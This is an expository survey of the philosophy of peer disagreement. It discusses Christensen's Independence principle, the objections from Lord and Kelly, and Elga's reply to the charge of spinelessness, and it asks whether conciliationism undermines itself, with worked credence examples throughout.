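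Some invented figures show how this works. Let s be the chance that either person makes an ordinary slip, and e the chance that your friend is joking, drunk or otherwise behaving oddly. Suppose you can rule out such behaviour for yourself. If we ignore the rare cases in which two things go wrong at once, then

P(you are right, given that you disagree) = (s + e) / (2s + e)

With mental arithmetic, s might be 2 per cent and e 0.01 per cent. The result is 0.0201/0.0401, so you should be about 50 per cent sure that you are right. With a sum checked many times, s might be one in a million. If e is still 0.01 per cent, the result is 0.000101/0.000102, or about 99 per cent.

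Lackey points out that you have the same personal information in both cases, and that the obvious difference is how confident you were justified in being. That might suggest that you are relying on your original reasoning, but only the reliability of the method changes in the calculation, which never uses the answer of $43. As Christensen says, you could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill. Bogardus doubts that you can know you used a reliable method without appealing to the reasoning you are supposed to set aside, since you know it by remembering that reasoning. Yet you can remember that you used a calculator three times and that it gave the same answer each time, without relying on what the answer was.

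Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, objects that on the most straightforward reading of Lackey's theory, personal information always breaks the tie when you have high justified confidence in a belief, so the theory permits dogmatism. Christensen's account is less vulnerable to this objection. When s is 2 per cent, you can be about 98 per cent confident before you hear from your friend and still have to drop to about 50 per cent afterward. High confidence protects your belief only if ordinary mistakes are also much rarer than odd behaviour.

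Justin gives another reason for not letting the strength of your evidence settle the matter. A pilot correctly works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel, and their readings support this conclusion to degree 0.99. Her co-pilot then warns her that they may be short of oxygen at this altitude. Pilots who are short of oxygen feel clear-headed but get such calculations right only half the time. She would be foolish to use her confidence about the fuel as a reason to dismiss the warning, even though her evidence about the fuel is excellent.

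Personal information is much less useful in disputes between groups. Suppose ten professors believe P and ten others deny it. *Disagreement and Public Controversy* points out that each professor can rule out joking or intoxication only for herself. To explain the dispute that way, she would have to suppose that such problems affected all her opponents and none of her allies. So even if you may ignore a friend who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, it does not follow that you may ignore the other side in a long-running controversy.

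### Lord's objection

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, grants that Christensen has an account that gives the right verdict in cases like these, but objects that Independence forbids a good reason for reaching it. In his main example, you have moved into an apartment where a woman named Adams used to live, and her mail still arrives. Priscilla, who sorts mail at the post office, believes that Adams lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do. Lord thinks you may dismiss Priscilla's belief by citing the reasons for your own, which are what you have seen inside the apartment and what the landlord told you.

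A defender could say that you should cite only the fact that you have more evidence than Priscilla. Lord finds this bizarre. He imagines a referee who stays silent while you say you have more evidence but blows a whistle when you begin to say what it is.

One might limit Independence to people who have the same evidence. In Lord's counterexample, a philosophy student, Ben, misidentifies the conclusion of a passage in an exam. His professor, John, has read the same words, but he may surely reject Ben's answer by pointing to the sentence that states the conclusion. Limiting the principle further, to epistemic peers, avoids this example. But the principle then no longer explains what is wrong with a student who dismisses his professor, or a layman who dismisses experts, by insisting that his own answer is correct. Christensen introduced Independence to explain that kind of dogmatism.

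Lord thinks even the version for peers is false. Suppose your roommate, Mark, toured the apartment with you, signed the same lease and has all your evidence, yet believes Adams lives there. According to Lord, you don't need to investigate whether Mark is drunk or on drugs, and you could still dismiss his belief if you found out he was in his right mind.

Here Lord and Christensen differ about what you should believe, not only about why. In the example of the carefully checked sum, suppose you learned enough about your friend to reduce the chance that she was behaving oddly from 0.01 per cent to one in a million. Under the formula, your chance of being right would then be only two-thirds. Such good evidence would be very hard to get, so this result is less damaging to Christensen than it may look. As he points out, a friend playing a trick on you might also assure you with a straight face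 that she was serious.

The mail example is harder to reconcile with Independence as Christensen first stated it, and the best response is probably to narrow the principle. Priscilla has never seen inside your apartment, so her opinion gives you no reason to think that you have misjudged what you saw there. Justin proposes a principle that fits this thought, on which your reasons for dismissing evidence that you are unreliable need only be independent of the reasoning that evidence calls into question and the belief you based on it. Rory and Max are peers about common historical knowledge, so Rory cannot dismiss Max's opinion by appealing to that knowledge, but she can appeal to the article she read, which went beyond it. So Rory may use some of her original evidence, as Lord wanted.

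Justin admits that he has not said exactly where common knowledge ends. For example, he leaves open whether something Rory vividly remembers from school counts as independent evidence. He also accepts that his principle allows some bad reasons, such as a mere feeling that the Black Death happened, and he relies on other principles to exclude them. A more serious problem is that many people know about the Black Death only as common knowledge, and they too seem entitled to dismiss Max. The principle also doesn't help with Mark, who has all your evidence. In these cases Justin would still need something like Christensen's appeal to what you know about yourself.

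Lord concludes that defenders of conciliationism cannot derive it from an independence principle, and should instead explain when a person's original reasons are strong enough to justify dismissing someone she had considered a peer. He does not claim to refute conciliationism.

### Does Independence throw evidence away?

Kelly argues that equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have formed opinions about it. Christensen calls the two peers in Kelly's example Right and Wrong. Right starts with a credence of 0.2, which the evidence supports, and Wrong starts at 0.8. Splitting the difference would move both to 0.5 whatever the evidence supported. Kelly thinks 0.5 would be sensible for a stranger who knew only their two opinions, but Right and Wrong still have the original evidence.

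In a companion case, Wrong has a credence of 0.7 and Wronger has 0.9, and they settle on 0.8. In Christensen's version, the evidence again supports only 0.2. Neither opinion was rational before they met, and Kelly finds it incredible that they could make a high credence rational just by comparing their mistakes. He adds that if the opinions of two or three peers determine what it is rational to believe, the opinion of one should too. Any credence that a generally competent person formed on her own would then be rational.

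Christensen agrees that 0.8 is not a rational credence for Wrong and Wronger. On the equal weight view, moving to 0.8 is the right response to one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion, but it does not correct their mistakes about the rest of the evidence. For the same reason, Right can be rational at 0.5 while Wrong is not. Right judged the original evidence correctly and then responded properly to further evidence that was misleading. The original evidence, like Right's opinion, was a reason for Wrong to lower their credence, but Wrong never responded to it properly.

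Kelly had considered this defence and thought it led to a new problem. After they talk, Right and Wrong have the same evidence and the same credence, so it seems impossible for only one of them to be rational. Christensen answers that evidence of a possible error bears differently on the person who may have made it than on anyone else. Suppose he takes part in a drug trial and there is a 50 per cent chance that he received a pill that impairs people's algebraic reasoning without their noticing. He should be much less confident of his answer to an algebra problem. Someone else who works on the same problem, and knows he may have taken the pill, has no reason to doubt her own answer.

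Similarly, Right can check her reasoning against Wrong's opinion but not against her own. If you calculate that the answer is 43, noticing that you got 43 gives you no further reason to believe it, but learning that a reliable friend also got 43 does. Right's only new reason to move is therefore a reason to move away from 0.2, whereas the original evidence and Right's opinion both give Wrong reason to move towards it. A third person who had the evidence and heard both opinions should end up below 0.5, because she should count Right's opinion as well as Wrong's. This also answers Kelly's argument about a person who has spoken to nobody, since that person's own opinion cannot be evidence that she reasoned well.

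Chaturvedi and Kashyap (2026), in *Conciliation without Command*, use a similar comparison to argue about where the duty to conciliate comes from. Fabienne Peter had argued that it comes from peers' accountability to each other, which gives a peer's claim an authority over you that mere evidence lacks. Chaturvedi and Kashyap imagine a logician, Gargi, who has a credence of 0.9 in some conclusion. They argue that she should drop to 0.5 if an equally reliable colleague has a credence of 0.1, and also if she learns that she has taken a drug that makes her right only half the time. In the drug case, she is accountable to nobody. She also could not be accountable to a peer who had died, but his contrary opinion would still be a reason for doubt. These examples are good evidence that accountability is not needed to explain why she should lose confidence. People who deliberate together may still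 have other obligations to one another, as Chaturvedi and Kashyap accept.

Kelly supports his total evidence view by reasoning that the opinions of Right and Wrong are about equally strong and point in opposite directions, so adding them to the original evidence should move the rational credence only part of the way towards 0.5. Christensen gives a counterexample to this pattern of reasoning. A visitor to a gallery sees a canvas that looks red, and then reads that half the canvases are red and the other half are white but lit to look red. This information is evenly balanced, yet the visitor's credence that the canvas is red should now be only 0.5. The information undermines the evidence from the canvas's appearance, which leaves him no reason to favour red over white.

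Christensen also argues that Kelly himself needs something like Independence. If the bill is $71.20, it follows with certainty that each share, with the tip and rounding, is $43. Someone who gave this reasoning its full weight could never lose confidence in the answer, however many people disagreed. Yet Kelly thinks that a mathematician who has found a genuine proof should become less confident if her colleagues, one after another, judge it unsound. She can do this only if she at least partly sets the proof aside. Chaturvedi and Kashyap accept this argument and conclude that any defensible version of the total evidence view must include something like Independence.

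But setting reasoning aside partly is different from setting it aside completely, and Christensen does not say how much of it Right should still count. Kelly can hold that someone who recognises a sound proof has a justification that one colleague's mistake does not easily remove. His view also explains why the number of peers matters, because independent opinions make up more of the total evidence as more peers reach them, until the original evidence hardly counts. Two people who made the same mistake do not become rational by learning that they agree, but a large number who made it independently might.

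Christensen agrees that Wrong should have judged the evidence better, so he and Kelly still disagree only about whether Right should move all the way to 0.5 or stay somewhat closer to 0.2. Kelly thinks Right should stay closer to 0.2 because she judged the evidence correctly. But Wrong also thinks he judged it correctly, so if he tries to follow Kelly's advice, he will stay closer to 0.8.

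## Whether the view requires giving up contested beliefs, including itself

People disagree far more about politics, ethics, religion and philosophy than about sums or horse races, which have answers that somebody can check. Nearly everyone knows thoughtful, well-informed people who reject their views on these contested subjects. If those people are peers, the equal weight view seems to require suspending judgment on almost everything controversial. Elga raises this objection to his own view and calls the result spinelessness. Feldman accepted suspending judgment in some hard cases, but Elga thinks it would be absurd as a general policy and denies that his view requires it.

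Elga also considers an objection about self-trust. If 99 peers have studied a question, your own careful thinking seems to count for only a hundredth of your final opinion, so you might as well poll people instead. He mostly accepts this consequence. If you get one answer to a sum and 99 people you consider your equals at arithmetic get another, you should be extremely confident that they are right. The reasoning comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who showed that a majority can be much more reliable than any of its members. If 99 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The figure would be much lower if they had all learned their opinion from the same teacher, as members of a political or philosophical school often have.

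### Ann and Beth

Elga answers the charge of spinelessness by arguing that people have fewer peers on controversial questions than they suppose. His example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, as Elga's formula requires, she expects Beth to be the mistaken one if they disagree about it. Ann therefore does not count Beth as a peer on abortion, though she may think her clever, honest and well informed.

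Arithmetic is different because you can judge how good a friend is at multiplication from her training and past results, without having a view on what 5,243,324 × 922 equals. Elga thinks most real controversies are more like abortion. The people you count as peers on a political question tend to share your general outlook, so they usually agree with you about that question too. If Beth has been wrong often enough about the linked questions, Ann should become more confident when she learns that Beth disagrees.

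This looks like advice to listen only to the like-minded. Elga replies that Ann should still hear Beth's arguments with an open mind, since his view concerns only how much the mere fact of disagreement should change her opinion. He adds that people with similar outlooks still disagree about some things, so his view requires much more deference than most people show. But Beth can discount Ann's opinion in the same way, and each then has a reason to distrust the other that depends on the views they dispute.

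A critic could therefore say that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one large disagreement and set it aside. Elga answers that if she did, there would be no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. In the same way, you cannot set aside your belief that the Earth exists and then say how confident you are that critics disliked one of Jennifer Lopez's films. Ann may still think that Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but her opinion about whether those abilities go with good moral judgment depends on her own moral views. Without a prior rating of Beth, the formula yields no result, so it does not require Ann to suspend judgment.

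Christensen is not convinced that so little would remain. Ann would still know that Beth is human, intelligent, honest and familiar with certain arguments, which may be enough for some estimate of her reliability. He credits Hilary Kornblith with an argument along these lines. He also observes that the pressure to compromise seems to weaken gradually as a disagreement widens, which is hard to explain if Ann at some point stops having any opinion of Beth.

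Elga's answer also protects some beliefs much better than others. He concedes that if Ann and Beth shared most of their political outlook and differed only about abortion and a few related matters, Ann would have to give Beth's opinion significant weight. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, points out that many philosophers who disagree are in this position, because they share the background assumptions they need to judge one another. So although Elga's appeal to clusters of related disagreements may protect Ann's view of abortion, it gives little protection to a philosopher's theory when her closest colleagues reject it.

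### The man in the foil hat

Christensen relies instead on his rule that you should move towards a dissenter's view only to the extent that you have independent reason to think her your equal. He compares it with the stricter rule he rejects by imagining a man in an aluminium foil hat who disagrees with you about some claim and adds that most people are completely deluded. The man says he has just seen Elvis in his morning waffle, and that Elvis told him only people in foil hats can think straight.

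The man disputes your sanity along with most of what you believe about the world. Independence forbids you to rely on the reasoning he disputes, so you have almost nothing left to show that you are the better judge. The stricter rule, which lets you keep your opinion only if you have an independent reason to trust yourself more, would then require you to move towards his. Anyone who rejected enough of your beliefs could force the same change, so that rule leads to general scepticism. Christensen's rule lets you keep your opinion, because you have no independent reason to think him your equal either.

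Christensen's rule also handles Ann's case more naturally than Elga's view does. What she knows about Beth's honesty and intelligence gives her some reason to respect Beth's opinion, though less than a diner has to respect a friend with a long record of correct sums. Ann should therefore lose some confidence, but less the more widely they disagree. Oddly, this means that you have less reason to lose confidence when someone rejects nearly everything you believe than when someone rejects a little of it. The man in the hat could also use the rule to ignore everyone else. The rule doesn't determine how much confidence Ann should lose either, and Christensen admits that it is far from a recipe.

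### Whether real peers are rare

Another way to limit how many contested beliefs the view requires people to give up is to deny that they often meet their peers. In *Religious Skepticism and Higher-Order Evidence*, King imagines two friends, James, a trainee Catholic priest, and Ashoka, a trainee Buddhist priest, who still disagree after carefully sharing their arguments for and against God's existence. Each also has his own religious experiences, the testimony of his own tradition, and his own intuitions about the arguments' premises. If these count as evidence, the two men have different evidence and are not peers in the usual sense. If only the shared arguments count, the experiences and upbringing still affect how each man responds to them. There is then no particular reason to expect that both respond equally well, and they would have trouble finding out if they did.

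King argues that loosening the definition of a peer to allow for small differences makes it easier to find counterexamples to the principle that peers who disagree should suspend judgment.

King's argument is effective against a principle that applies only to people with the same evidence and equal ability, but much less so against Elga's formula, which depends only on how likely you are to be right if you disagree. If James thinks he has a 55 per cent chance of being right in a disagreement with Ashoka, he should be 55 per cent confident that he is right, which is hardly enough for belief. Feldman's detectives with separate files also had different evidence, yet they still seemed to have reason to suspend judgment. King himself says James has not been shown to be Ashoka's superior, and he argues that several kinds of higher-order evidence may together threaten religious belief even if no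 peers disagree about it.

### The view applied to itself

Philosophers also disagree about conciliationism, and they know one another's arguments well. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, sets out the resulting problem in three steps:

1. If people recognise that they disagree with their peers about a claim, they should suspend judgment about it.
2. Philosophers recognise that they disagree with their peers about conciliationism.
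3. So these philosophers should suspend judgment about conciliationism.

If the argument is sound, conciliationists should stop believing their own view. The view could still be true, since a claim can be true even if nobody is justified in believing it. Conciliationists cannot avoid this conclusion by saying that Kelly is no longer a peer because he rejects equal weight, since that would beg the question in the way that Independence forbids.

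In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson (2013) reprints a 2007 argument that the equal weight view also leads to incoherent advice. Apollo, a recent convert to the view, has a credence of 0.7 that an injured baseball star will play that night. His friend Telemachus, a peer about baseball, has a credence of 0.3, so Apollo moves to 0.5. Another friend then defends the right-reasons view and persuades Telemachus of it. On that view, Apollo should have stayed at 0.7 because he had judged the evidence correctly. Of four friends who are peers in philosophy, two now accept the equal weight view and two reject it, so if Apollo follows the view, his credence in the view itself should be only 0.5.

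If Apollo gives equal credence to a rule that recommends 0.5 and a rule that recommends 0.7, it seems he should settle on 0.6. He could coherently stay at 0.5 only if he were certain of equal weight, and the view itself rules out that certainty. Weatherson thinks that moving to 0.6 doesn't solve the problem, because it abandons the intuition that peers should meet halfway. Apollo's opponents also do not accept that anyone should compromise about equal weight, so he would have to compromise with them about that too. His credence in the view would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 and then keep falling towards zero.

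Weintraub replies that the later compromises count the same disagreement again, as if someone changed her mind each time she reread the same newspaper. A conciliationist can instead look for a credence that is stable, using a method Weintraub takes from Matt Weiner. Suppose she begins certain of equal weight, while her opponent is certain that nobody should ever give way to a peer. Let c be her final credence in equal weight. If equal weight is correct, c should be 0.5, the midpoint between them. If her opponent is correct, she should have stayed at 1. Weighting the two recommendations by how likely she thinks each view is gives

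c = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 1

so c is 2/3, which Weintraub thinks may be enough for belief. If she began at a more modest 0.8, she would end at about 0.57.

Her doubts about equal weight also reduce how far she must compromise on other questions. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 in another philosophical claim that her opponent is certain is false. Averaging would take her down to 0.4, but if her credence in equal weight is 0.57, the same weighting leaves her at about 0.57 in the claim. Weintraub welcomes this as a milder answer to the charge of spinelessness than Elga's. To avoid the charge of incoherence, Weintraub adds that a person should settle her view of the rule before applying it, just as a driver who suspects her brakes should check them before setting off. This procedure is consistent, but a credence of 0.57 in equal weight is a weak commitment to the theory, and the procedure gives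 up the claim that people should meet their peers halfway.

### Elga's exemption

Elga responded differently in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010). In *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*, Gausselin explains Elga's argument using Elga's example of two consumer magazines. One magazine's editors recommend buying only toaster X, and the other's recommend buying only toaster Y. The first editors also tell their readers to follow the second magazine's advice, so nobody can do everything the first editors recommend. Elga thinks that a rule for responding to evidence is incoherent in the same way if it sometimes recommends a competing rule. He concludes that people should compromise about everything except the right response to disagreement. He denies that this exception is arbitrary, because any fundamental rule must be "dogmatic with respect to its own correctness" to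 give consistent advice.

Consistency may require some such exception for the view itself, but that is not a reason to believe the resulting rule. Weintraub points out that a magazine's editors cannot make it the best magazine by declaring that it is. It must pass the same tests they apply to its rivals. Christensen objected that he is as prone to blunders when thinking about disagreement as about anything else.

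Weatherson argues that the exception protects the wrong belief. In his example, everyone knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person says that there are four pieces of fruit and another says five, while two philosophers disagree about how those two should respond. On Elga's modified view, the person who says four should give some ground, but the philosopher with the correct theory of disagreement need not, even though her question is much harder than counting to four. A conciliationist could reply that the fruit question is so easy that the first person may keep her answer anyway. But the same objection applies to the restaurant bill, where the diner must become less confident in her sum while the philosopher may remain sure of a disputed theory.

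John Pittard offers a less arbitrary reason for the exemption. If your opponent thinks that people should hold firm when they disagree, then by holding firm about the equal weight view you defer to her way of reasoning, though not to her conclusion. Weintraub objects that you would be deferring to her only once, so that you could keep applying a policy she rejects to every later disagreement.

### Living with the tension

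Christensen accepts the problem instead of exempting his view from it. In a 2013 paper, he argued that when people disagree about conciliationism itself, a conciliationist cannot fully satisfy both the ideal of taking evidence of her own errors seriously and the ideal of avoiding credences she thinks are irrational. By 2021 he had come to think that violating the second ideal can be perfectly rational.

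In one of Gausselin's examples, Dara is a student whose expert professors all wrongly teach that only deductive arguments can make a belief rational, although they allow that inductive evidence can show a belief to be accurate. Dara has excellent inductive evidence that his sandwich will nourish rather than poison him. He can rationally believe that it will, and also rationally believe, on his professors' authority, that this belief is not rational. Similarly, a conciliationist might reasonably keep compromising with her peers while doubting that it is rational to do so.

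The example depends on the professors separating rationality from accuracy. Weintraub points out that many disputes about disagreement don't involve this separation. Two conciliationists may both care only about accuracy and disagree about how far a person should move towards a peer's view. If one of them comes to doubt her own rule, she has reason to doubt that following it will give her accurate credences, so she cannot follow it as comfortably as Dara eats his sandwich.

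Clayton Littlejohn defends conciliationism more simply. According to Dixon, he denies that Elga has shown any inconsistency and does not find the self-undermining problem very worrying. The view may be true even if the present dispute prevents philosophers from justifiably believing it, and the dispute may one day end. This position is coherent, but for now it does not entitle Littlejohn to believe the view he defends.

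### Dixon's case against every reply

Some philosophers deny that conciliationism undermines itself, and others accept that it does but think the damage is temporary or unimportant. Dixon argues that neither reply can succeed, because both rely on premises that their defenders' peers dispute, and by conciliationist standards the defenders should suspend judgment about those premises. Examples include Elga's exemption and Bogardus's claim that we can "just see" that the equal weight view is true, which many philosophers deny. Littlejohn's hope is unlikely to be fulfilled, since philosophers rarely reach a consensus about anything substantial.

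Will Fleisher suggests that conciliationists could endorse their view without believing it, just as scientists often pursue and defend theories that are too controversial to believe. This practice benefits inquiry because it leads researchers to explore more alternatives. Dixon replies that philosophers also dispute whether endorsement is the right attitude. He concludes that conciliationism will almost certainly never be justified, and that people should therefore believe it is probably false.

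That last step goes too far. Dixon thinks conciliationism will remain unjustified because peers will continue to dispute it, but their dispute matters only if disagreement has roughly the force that conciliationists say it has. Someone who rejects conciliationism therefore cannot use the dispute as a reason to disbelieve it, and someone who accepts it has a reason to suspend judgment, not to disbelieve it.

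Justin answers Dixon in terms of credence rather than belief. If conciliationists take a weighted average of their peers' credences, and most of those peers favour conciliationism while only a few firmly reject it, they could end up fairly confident in it. With eight peers at 0.8 and two at 0.1, for example, a plain average is 0.66. This shows that a conciliatory view need not undermine itself, which is all Justin claims, but not that conciliationists can be confident now. Christensen wrote in 2009 that philosophers were divided roughly evenly about conciliationism, and an even division would leave conciliationists near 0.5.

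Gausselin presents a related problem that would remain even if conciliationism could exempt itself. The problem builds on an example of Mulligan's in which Tom regards Jimmy as his peer. They disagree about a philosophical theory, and Tom suspends judgment. The next day Jimmy tells him, "I'm not your intellectual equal", and advises him to ignore Jimmy's opinions. Tom's credence that they are peers is 0.9 and Jimmy's is 0.1, so Tom moves to 0.5 and no longer believes Jimmy is his peer. It now seems he should return to his original view of the theory, but he stopped regarding Jimmy as a peer only because he trusted Jimmy's judgment. Gausselin argues that conciliationism therefore gives Tom incompatible advice. Elga's exemption does not help, because whether Jimmy is a peer is an ordinary empirical question, and nobody should be dogmatic about that.

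Elga's formula seems to handle this case better than Gausselin allows. Tom can treat Jimmy's remark as one of the circumstances of their disagreement, and estimate how likely he is to be right when someone with Jimmy's record disagrees with him and calls himself the weaker thinker. This probability may be well above 0.5, or close to it if people like Jimmy are often too modest. Either way, Tom makes one estimate from everything he knows about Jimmy, so he does not have to trust Jimmy first and then stop trusting him. Such an estimate does not settle the dispute about conciliationism, because the philosophers who reject conciliationism also reject Elga's formula.
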